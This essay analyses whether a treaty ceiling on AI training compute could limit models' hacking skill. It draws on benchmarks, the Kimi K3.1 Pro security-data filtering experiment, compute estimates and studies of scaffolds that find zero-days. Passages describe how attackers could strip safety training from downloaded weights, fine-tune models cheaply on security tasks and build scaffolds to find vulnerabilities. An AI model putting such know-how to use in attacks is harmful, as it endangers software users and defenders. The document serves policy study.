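Hacking is very well suited to reinforcement learning, which needs tasks whose results a computer can check. Checking whether an attack worked is far easier than inventing one, and open-source software offers a nearly endless supply of practice targets. Anthropic had already built isolated test environments for training coding agents, and it had experience with hacking tasks from its safety evaluations. Converting some of that material into training exercises would have been a natural next step.

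The pattern of Mythos Preview's scores is also consistent with targeted training. More pre-training usually brings broad, moderate gains, whereas a spike in one skill tends to come from data and exercises aimed at that skill. Mythos Preview made very large gains in hacking, substantial ones in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. AI developers had achieved similar spikes in competition mathematics and software engineering the year before. On this view, large models have a lot of unused capacity, and a good set of exercises can turn a mediocre hacker into an excellent one. Another laboratory or an open-source group would then be able to build such exercises without a frontier-sized computing budget.

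In its system card for the model, Anthropic reports "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks", so hacking was not the only skill that improved. But it could still have improved more than the others.

The rival explanation also gives coding ability an important role. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes manages to do, so a model that never completes an attack has no successes to learn from, however many exercises its developers supply. General software skill lets the model succeed occasionally at the start, and security training would then amplify that ability. The two explanations therefore disagree about how much each stage contributed to the final skill.

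### Whether Mythos Preview's jump was special to hacking

One way to test the rival explanation is to measure how far the model departed from the existing trend in hacking, then look for a similar departure in programming. Epoch AI measured the departure in hacking with its Cyber-ECI, an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them measure how well models build exploits. Only one, in which models write rules for detecting attacks, is explicitly about defence.

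Averaging the scores would not work, because few models have taken every test and some tests are much harder than others. The Cyber-ECI adapts the method of Epoch's general capabilities index, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the score rises as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and one two units above scores 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

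Epoch then fitted a straight line to the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its level about seven months before the trend would have (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch had found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some people saw little difference between the two.

The index depends on some rough inputs. Epoch had to read some scores off published graphs, and the benchmarks allow different numbers of attempts. It also had to guess the highest achievable score on tests that contained impossible tasks. On ExploitGym, for example, it treated 65% as the maximum, because the benchmark's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could lead to full exploits. Epoch reports that its results hardly change for any maximum of 50% or more, so this guess probably matters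 little.

The model's seven-month lead over the hacking trend does not by itself show that the skills separate, because the Cyber-ECI would look the same if the model were also seven months ahead in programming. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software results, the doubling time shortened only from 4.2 months to 4, whereas the model substantially exceeded AISI's trends for hacking. One extra model can move a fitted line only so far, and AISI's hacking tasks were too short to measure the model properly. Still, the comparison suggests that hacking improved more than programming did, and that security training contributed at least somewhat.

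The jump was also clearer for some kinds of hacking than for others. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview after other AI tools had already searched the code. That models became good at finding vulnerabilities before exploiting them is roughly what one would expect from the missing length check, since the ability to find vulnerabilities comes with ordinary coding ability, while exploiting them takes either much greater reliability or specialised practice.

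### Good programmers that hack less well

If hacking skill depended only on coding ability, no model could be near the frontier in one and far behind in the other. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, seemed to be such a model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model trails only the most powerful closed models overall and reaches frontier level across the company's evaluations, and long programming jobs are among its main purposes.

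Kimi K3 did much worse at exploits. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) gave it 41 browser flaws from ExploitBench, and it never managed to run code of its own choosing. The most capable models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 also got about halfway through AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, while the best American models got nearly nine-tenths of the way. Refusals probably don't explain the gap, because CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

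The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. If Kimi K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming, it might have copied those skills without seeing many exploits. This would be good evidence that general coding skill can improve without a matching gain in hacking skill, but it depends on Kratsios's allegation being true.

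The gap was also narrower than the exploit scores imply. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records strong results on short, well-defined tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption. Kimi K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack, and it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It had most of the component skills but could not yet combine them into the hardest exploits.

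Meta's Code World Model, a much smaller model built for programming, gives a more ambiguous result. It has 32 billion parameters and competes with larger models on software engineering benchmarks. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it solved 10 of Cybench's 40 challenges, as many as Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's 480-billion-parameter coding model. On a set of vulnerable practice machines, it completed 41% of the intermediate steps, against 54% for Qwen3-Coder, and neither model took over any machine. Being good at code did not make it an unusually good hacker for its time. But all the models in the comparison did badly on the harder tests, so differences between them would be hard to see. Meta also gave them only basic tools and did not retrain them to remove their safety training, and some models described an attack in general terms instead of carrying it out.

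### Removing the security data

Comparing Moonshot's next model with Kimi K3 is close to an experiment, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's finding that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general mid-training data (mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training) and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

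Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. That may be true, but security exercises teach hacking fairly directly. Moonshot's account therefore shows how a developer could sincerely describe hacking skill as a by-product even though its training mix included such exercises. It is unknown whether anything similar happened at Anthropic.

Before publishing the model's parameters, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared versions of the model on its own exploit test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with protections switched on. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained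 with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

The 9.5-point fall slightly understates the effect, because the scores are near the top of the scale. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement over its predecessor, gaining about 48 points without the security material compared with about 57 with it. This is the best evidence that hacking skill rises with general coding ability, because it compares two versions of one model and does not depend on what anyone intended.

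The result may understate the full effect of removing security knowledge, for two reasons. First, K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3 and presumably kept what Kimi K3 had learned about security, so filtering the data from the beginning might achieve more. Second, the filter may have missed relevant material. It is hard to see how it could have caught everything, because ordinary software engineering exercises can also teach security skills. For example, repairing a program that crashes on long inputs teaches the model to find missing length checks.

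AISI has since tested the filtered model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. No open-weight model had reached this level before. The result makes sense if an intrusion depends more on planning, tools and persistence than on specialised knowledge of exploits, since Moonshot had kept the training that develops those general skills. Despite the filtering, the released model reached a level of skill that had been the frontier only months earlier.

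The filtered model, K3.1 Pro, was still excellent at programming. Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the company's own test of long programming jobs, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. A developer can therefore filter out security data and still have a model near the frontier in coding. Filtering may still have lowered K3.1 Pro's coding ability, because it also had far more training than K3, which could have masked a loss. Measuring the effect would require coding tests of models trained with and without the security material, the comparison Moonshot made for exploits.

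Among the top models, a somewhat higher coding score doesn't guarantee greater hacking skill. In the same table of scores, K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench by 65.7% to 58.2%, yet Moonshot says its model is still behind the best closed models at exploits. Maier points out that the coding scores come from a mixture of public leaderboards, other companies' reports and Moonshot's own runs, so the ranking may not be exact.

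According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a more modest goal than eliminating the skill. Filtering may be adequate for it, but would be a poor basis for promising that a model cannot hack.

### What the link means for a ceiling

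If a model's coding ability determined its hacking ability, a ceiling low enough to restrain coding would also restrain hacking, and nobody could easily evade it with special data. But governments would be limiting programming itself, because no developer could sell a model that repairs subtle flaws in unfamiliar software yet cannot find them. Inspectors would also gain a useful early warning, since they could watch ordinary coding scores during training without running dangerous tests.

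If hacking skill were only loosely linked to general coding ability, a ceiling on training compute would forbid large models whose developers had left out security training and permit smaller ones whose developers had included a lot of it. Governments would do better to control that training, by restricting the environments in which models practise attacks or by requiring developers to filter their data. Coding scores would be a poor warning of hacking skill, because a developer could raise that skill sharply without changing the scores much.

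The evidence from Moonshot suggests that removing security material from a strong coding model leaves most of its hacking skill in place, so a compute ceiling that limited hacking would also limit programming. Adding security material still raises the skill, so two models with equal training compute can differ in how dangerous they are. The same underlying model can also gain a great deal of hacking skill after pre-training, as K3.1 Pro did, and a ceiling that counted only pre-training compute would miss that gain. To be safe, negotiators would have to set the limit for the developer who trains hardest on attacks, and it would also bind developers who wanted only a good programming model.

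## Where a cyber-motivated ceiling would have to be set

To set a ceiling that limits AI hacking, negotiators would need to know how much compute it takes to train a model with the skill they fear. Only rough estimates exist, because the developers of the strongest models seldom publish their training compute, outsiders have tended to overestimate it, and the amount needed for a given skill keeps falling.

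### Compute estimates for models that can hack

When a developer publishes a model's size and its number of training tokens, anyone can estimate its training compute with the 6ND formula. For closed models, outsiders have to estimate it from prices, chip supplies and running speed. Training compute can be hard to estimate for open-weight models too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but very large models usually use only some of their parameters for each token. N in the formula counts only the parameters in use, so the total is a poor guide to training compute.

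In December 2026, Anthropic made an unusual disclosure about its training compute. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to a LessWrong discussion that backslashN (2026) began in *backslashN's Shortform*, this count includes post-training, and many of the models used considerably less. But Anthropic gave no figure for any single model, and the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

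In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind frontier models, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the line and that the larger Mythos and Fable models were not. He had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. After the disclosure, he considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of that, about 7.5 × 10^25. He assumes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

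These guesses can be set beside hacking results, though no two rows below rest on quite the same evidence:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Hacking skill |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 (MIRI) | Probably a time horizon of six minutes or less, since that was the best any model managed in mid-2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Perhaps 7.5 × 10^25 (Nesov) | 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, on average |
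| Claude Mythos Preview | Perhaps 3 × 10^26, if it was similar to Fable 5 | 22 of the 32 steps at first; a later checkpoint finished 6 runs in 10 |

The last row assumes that Mythos Preview and Fable 5 took about the same compute. Anthropic's published curve of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, gives some support for this. Both models have a loss of 0.250, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

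On these numbers, a model that gets halfway through the simulated attack and one that can finish it differ by about a factor of four in training compute. Nesov revised the estimate for the Opus models by the same factor in a single day. Setting a ceiling that allows models that get halfway but not models that can finish would require much better information than anyone outside the companies has.

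The uncertainty comes partly from what counts as an operation. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained the Opus models with 8-bit numbers, but he now thinks it may have used 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. A chip usually performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. The same chips running for the same time can therefore perform quite different numbers of operations, so a treaty would have to specify how to count low-precision ones.

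### A ceiling at 10^26

10^26 is an obvious candidate for a ceiling because it already appears in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But Kaplan's statement implies that a ceiling there would have let Anthropic train most of the models it released in 2026. If Nesov is right about which ones, they include Claude Opus 4.6, whose hacking time horizon was about three hours.

A ceiling at 10^26 would have blocked Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which Epoch AI estimates was the first model above that figure. At the time, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later, the same ceiling would probably have permitted a model far more capable at hacking.

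The ceiling might still have stopped Anthropic from training Mythos Preview and Fable 5 as it did. But Nesov thinks that training methods which became available during 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. With those methods, a developer would need about 10^26 operations to train a model as good as Fable 5. The ceiling would have delayed that level of skill, probably by a year or less.

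Kaplan expects the limit to matter even less in future. In 凤凰网's account of his argument, a developer that did not restrict the pace of its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. This is hard to dismiss as self-serving, because the disclosure suggests that much of Anthropic's model range could fall outside laws written around 10^26, and the company has been asking since June 2026 for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10^25.

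Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A ceiling on a single run does not limit most of that use. Epoch AI found that the final training run for GPT-5 took less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Companies use experiments to find ways to get more skill from fewer operations, so a per-run ceiling does not restrict the work that makes it less effective over time.

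An incident can also prompt calls for a compute threshold that has no bearing on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face triggered no disclosure duty under SB 53. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the gap concerned the stage of development and that lowering the threshold from 10^26 would not close it.

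### How fast a ceiling wears out

Algorithmic progress means getting the same skill from less training compute, through better model designs, better training methods and better data. Suppose a skill takes C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If the ceiling is k times lower than C₀, developers can reach the skill legally once C(t) has fallen to C₀ / k. That happens when g^t = k, or

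t = ln(k) / ln(g)

The table gives the result for two values of g:

| How far the ceiling is below today's requirement (k) | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 300 times | 5.2 years | 3.2 years |

The bottom row roughly matches MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations. If Mythos Preview took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, that limit is 300 times lower, and developers working within it would reach Mythos Preview's level in three to five years.

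The margin would start shrinking before the treaty took effect. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect in one to two years. At a sixfold annual rate, a hundredfold margin would shrink to less than threefold during two years of negotiation, and developers would use up the rest about seven months later.

Negotiators could also choose how long a delay they want and work back to a ceiling. To keep a skill that now takes 3 × 10^26 operations out of reach for five years, they would need a ceiling of about 1.2 × 10^24 at the threefold rate, or 4 × 10^22 at the sixfold rate. Sixteen H100 chips at top speed would perform 4 × 10^22 operations in about four weeks, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor a cluster that small. A ten-year delay at the threefold rate would require a ceiling of 5 × 10^21, which is below the level at which MIRI would begin monitoring. MIRI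 chose that level so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), whom MIRI cites. They measured how much compute language models needed to predict text equally well. A later paper led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts the rate at about sixfold, using a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Both rates describe general ability. Applying them to hacking assumes that the compute needed for a given level of hacking skill falls at the same pace. There is no good measurement of whether it does, and security training could make it fall faster.

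The studies also had to rely on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates have been too high for recent models, as Anthropic says they have been for Claude, efficiency has improved faster than the studies found. MIRI likewise thinks the recent trend is much faster than threefold.

Progress may be slower under a low ceiling, however. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one design saves 10% at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, a rate measured at the frontier overstates what developers could achieve at 10^24, and the ceiling would last longer than the table implies, though no one knows how much longer.

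A constant g also assumes that research continues as before, but MIRI's agreement would restrict research on algorithms as well as training. Inspectors would probably keep a list of permitted methods and allow monitored runs to use only algorithms that predate the agreement. If this worked, g would fall towards 1 and a ceiling could last indefinitely. But restricting research would be far more intrusive than counting operations, because a few researchers can develop and share new methods without a large data centre. MIRI describes its two thresholds as a gamble that neither the old methods nor any illicit new ones will be good enough.

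### Models that anyone can already download

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling would apply only to future training, so attackers would still have at least the capability of existing open-weight models. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far those models lagged behind the frontier. Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then measured the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the earlier closed model that had done about equally well.

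GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, but on AISI's cyber ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

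The longer figure has weaker support because AISI has few ranges and a model can stall on one for lack of either a hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The lag also varies between open-weight developers. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

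Kimi K3 followed in July. In AISI and CAISI's joint assessment, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, which would put Kimi K3 about five months behind by this measure. The strongest closed models finished the range six or seven times in ten, while Kimi K3 finished it only once.

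The gap on exploits was wider. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 did not complete any exploits. Its score came from the credit ExploitBench gives for partial progress, such as reproducing a crash or gaining control over some of the program's memory.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the institutes based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, which makes it much less certain than other models' ratings. That is a good reason to give the separate results more weight. They also note that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which matters little for a ceiling.

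AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October, came close to doing so. It matched Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, on three of AISI's newer ranges. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the lag on those ranges was about four months.

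Once a developer has published a model's parameters, no later agreement can withdraw them. Forkast reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters on 27 July 2026. Anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can copy and share them, remove the safety training, and run the model on unmonitored private machines. Running a model involves no training, so a training-compute ceiling does not apply. The draft treaty's limit on post-training would restrict large-scale retraining of old models, but it would not reduce their existing capabilities.

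Hardware requirements partly limit who can run Kimi K3. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. A hobbyist's computer couldn't run it, but a criminal group could rent the machines, and a state would have no trouble. Controls on renting chips might therefore hinder some attackers where a training ceiling could not.

Open-weight models also trail closed models by less time than a treaty would take. If the gap is four to seven months and an agreement takes one to two years, open-weight developers will probably have published models that can hack as well as today's best before the ceiling applies to anyone. Governments could prevent this only by restricting publication in the meantime.

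### Three places to put the limit

Suppose first that governments set the ceiling at 10^27 operations, just above today's models. This would constrain the next generation. Anthropic has postponed its next large pre-training run to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. The ceiling would force the company to shrink the run, whatever the model was for. But existing models would remain, and models' hacking skill would keep growing as methods improved. After one year, 10^27 operations would achieve what takes 3 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 today.

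A ceiling at the present frontier is harder to define, because the strongest models are not public. Anthropic had three unreleased models in the second half of 2026. The November one scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Their training compute is unknown. If the frontier is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a ceiling there would prevent larger models but allow every developer to catch up with Fable 5 and then pass it with better methods.

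Only a ceiling well below the frontier, such as 10^24, would stop developers from training new models with today's hacking skill.

| Ceiling | New models it would block | Hacking skill still available |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27, just above today's models | The next, larger generation | Everything that exists now, plus steady improvement |
| 3 × 10^26, near today's frontier | Anything larger than Fable 5, by Nesov's estimate | Everything that exists now, plus slower improvement |
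| 10^24, well below the frontier | Nearly all competitive general-purpose models | Existing models; new ones catch up in three to five years unless research is restricted |

Critics might call a cyber-motivated ceiling a general freeze on AI under another name. That is close to the truth for the lowest placement, though "rollback" may be more accurate. Developers could keep using their existing models, but any new model they trained from scratch would be worse than those for several years, or permanently if the restrictions on research held. This would affect translation and medicine as much as hacking.

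A government could try to narrow the effect by exempting models that never learn to program, such as weather-forecasting models. The exemption would cover some useful science but not chatbots or coding agents, because nearly all general-purpose models learn to program, and Moonshot's filtering experiment showed that much of the hacking skill remains when a developer removes the security material.

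A ceiling of 10^26 or higher would not freeze general capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been legal under a ceiling of 10^26, and their general capabilities rose quickly that year. Such a limit restricts the size of training runs but leaves open other ways of improving models. It fails against hacking for the same reason, since the methods that improve a model's programming within the limit also improve its attacks.

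Governments might still want the higher ceiling if it delayed each new level of hacking skill by six months to a year, because defenders could use that time to repair software before attackers had equally good models. The benefit would depend on defenders having access to the best existing models during the delay, and on attackers not finding a way to reach the same skill sooner with less training compute.

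## Ways to gain hacking skill below the ceiling

An attacker who can't train a larger model can still hack better by retraining an existing model on security work, building a better scaffold around it, or using more inference compute on each target. A ceiling on training compute would restrict only the largest retraining runs and would not affect scaffolding or inference. With this kind of help, small, cheap models can already do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities. These methods have so far helped less with the hardest exploits and long intrusions.

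### Retraining an existing model

Developers usually make a specialised security model by taking a general model that can already write code and training it further. They train it either on security text, which mainly adds knowledge, or on capture-the-flag puzzles and other tasks that a computer can check, which mainly teach the model to use what it already knows.

Both methods can take very little compute. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of security text would take about 4.8 × 10^20 operations by the 6ND formula. The draft treaty's limit on post-training is about 200 times higher.

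*Hephaestus* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Foundation Security LLM, built on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, as an early example of a specialised security model. Specialised models can also be large, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security version of a frontier model. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues for specialised models and reports more than 100 zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in popular open-source projects, including parts of Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many machines. But this count is weak evidence that retraining helped, because general models with good scaffolds have also found many flaws.

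OpenAI ran a more direct test in 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers tried to make the model as good at hacking as they could, to estimate what a determined attacker might do with it. They assumed the attacker had expertise in training models and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

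Researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back professional-level challenges for the final test. On those, the retrained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It also scored below o3, which OpenAI rated well below its High threshold for hacking. On five small cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints.

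The researchers found several reasons for the small gain. Removing a model's refusals can unlock skill it already has, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Web access hardly helped, because the retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security. The model still had these weaknesses after OpenAI's extensive training in general agentic work, and retraining it on a few hundred puzzles did not fix them.

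OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. The researchers also acknowledge that their training set was small and contained no real-world zero-days, and that their scaffold was simple. The experiment is good evidence that one set of puzzles added little to one 2025 model, but it can't rule out larger gains from better material. Moonshot's later comparison found a gain from security material.

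The gpt-oss result gives some support for a ceiling. If a model's general ability limits what security training can add, then keeping new general models weak would also keep new specialised ones weak. But attackers don't have to start from a new model. They can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far better at hacking than gpt-oss even before any retraining.

Some of this retraining could exceed a treaty's compute limit. At MIRI's figure of about a million dollars per 10^24 operations, a seven-figure budget would buy at least ten times the compute the draft treaty allows for post-training. But useful security training may need much less. gpt-oss uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so a thousand attempts at each of the 264 challenges, at 100,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 8 × 10^20 operations. A lack of good training tasks or a capable starting model is likely to limit this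 training before the compute cap does.

### Better scaffolds

A scaffold can supply much of what a weak model lacks. It can break a large job into small ones, keep notes, run conventional security tools and check the model's output. This makes it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. They planted nine weaknesses, each of a different kind, in a program of about 550 lines. A pipeline built around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters found all nine in about four minutes on an ordinary laptop. They then removed the pipeline's handcrafted parts, including a pattern search for suspicious code and a set of prepared test inputs. On its own, the model pointed to two of the nine weaknesses in the code, but it found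 none by the stricter standard of writing an input that crashed the program.

This is poor evidence that a tiny model can become good at hacking. Conventional techniques made seven of the nine finds, and the one find credited to the model's own reading of the code repeated what another component had already found. The researchers had also improved the pipeline over five versions against these same nine weaknesses, so they do not expect the perfect score to carry over to other software. Because they never varied the model's size, the study can't show whether a larger model could have found the weaknesses without the handcrafted parts.

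AgentFlow is stronger evidence because it was tested on real software. Riegler and colleagues describe it as a system that automatically proposes changes to a scaffold and keeps improving it while the model stays the same. Its developers ran it against a widely used web browser, using an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters per token. It found ten zero-days, and the browser's maker confirmed them all. Two were critical flaws that allowed an escape from the sandbox.

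The search took 192 GPUs seven days. If they were H100s running at top speed, they performed at most about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, roughly a ninth of MIRI's proposed limit for a training run. None of this computation would count towards a training ceiling. A ceiling of 10^26 operations would also have allowed the model, because with 32 billion active parameters it would reach that figure only after about 520 trillion training tokens, which is implausibly many. It would reach 10^24 after about 5 trillion tokens, so a ceiling that low might well have blocked it.

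Scaffolds also help when the target is a web application. *ChainAgent* (2026) tests a system that looks for flaws an attacker could combine. Using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the system found 136 real vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's general coding agent Codex found 58. Codex also did badly at working out how the flaws fit together, even when it ran on GPT-5.4.

How much a scaffold adds seems to depend on the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, searched a real production codebase whose flaws were not yet public. They first gave four models a minimal instruction, then gave them detailed guidance and a map of how the code's functions connect. The scores below count confirmed security flaws, weighted by severity:

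| Model | Minimal instruction | Guidance and code map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model | 54 | 100.5 | 86% |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model | 118 | 160.5 | 36% |
| Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model | 258.5 | 309 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, a frontier model | 305.5 | 311.5 | 2% |

The help nearly doubled Gemma's score, but it was still only about a third of GPT-5.5's. Composer-2.5, which was already close to GPT-5.5, caught up. The percentages are rough because each setting had only two runs and results varied widely between runs. Three of the four models found more flaws with the guidance alone than with the guidance and map together, so more elaborate scaffolds are not always better.

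The same study ran 24 combinations of model and software with one standard scaffold. Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, found an average of 96 confirmed security flaws per run, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 95. Qwen's false-report rate was 8.8%, compared with 5.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but each confirmed flaw cost $0.37 instead of $0.87. No single model found more than about 60% of the 265 flaws found across all runs, so an attacker or defender could find many more by combining several cheap models.

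These results apply to one codebase, and finding its flaws is much easier than exploiting a hardened browser. They still cast doubt on the idea that a training ceiling could keep vulnerability discovery scarce, because a 27-billion-parameter model is well within a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

Strong models can benefit from scaffolds too. *MetaVul* (2026) uses automatic feedback to improve the scaffold, the software around a model, for the task of telling vulnerable functions from patched ones. Accuracy rose by up to 23.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 25.8 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Better scaffolds may therefore raise every model's skill without closing the gap between models.

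The model still matters when the scaffold stays the same. *CyberGym* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in the same scaffold on the latest versions of many open-source projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common.

A scaffold also seems to be useless if the model is below some minimum level of ability. Niels Provos, a security researcher, describes his own system in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). With the open-weight GLM 5.1, it found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library. A smaller model could not run the workflow at all. Provos also guided a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, by hand to work out how serious the flaw was. The title's "any model" is an overstatement, but GLM 5.1 was good enough for discovery, and anyone can download it.

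Scaffolds use no training compute, so regulators have no easy way to count them. Riegler and colleagues point out that under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

### More computation for each target

Letting a model work longer can greatly improve its hacking skill. In Lyptus's study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens more than tripled its time horizon, which equals about ten months of progress at the recent doubling time. Lyptus raised the budget only for tasks the model had failed, so part of the gain may have come from a second try. Even so, using five times as many tokens costs far less than ten months of AI development.

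AISI similarly found on its cyber ranges that models would probably keep improving beyond the 100 million tokens allowed per run, and that recent models gained the most from extra tokens. Inference compute therefore cannot fully replace training. An attacker with a weak model gains less from each extra token, so a ceiling that kept models weak would also reduce what attackers could gain from inference.

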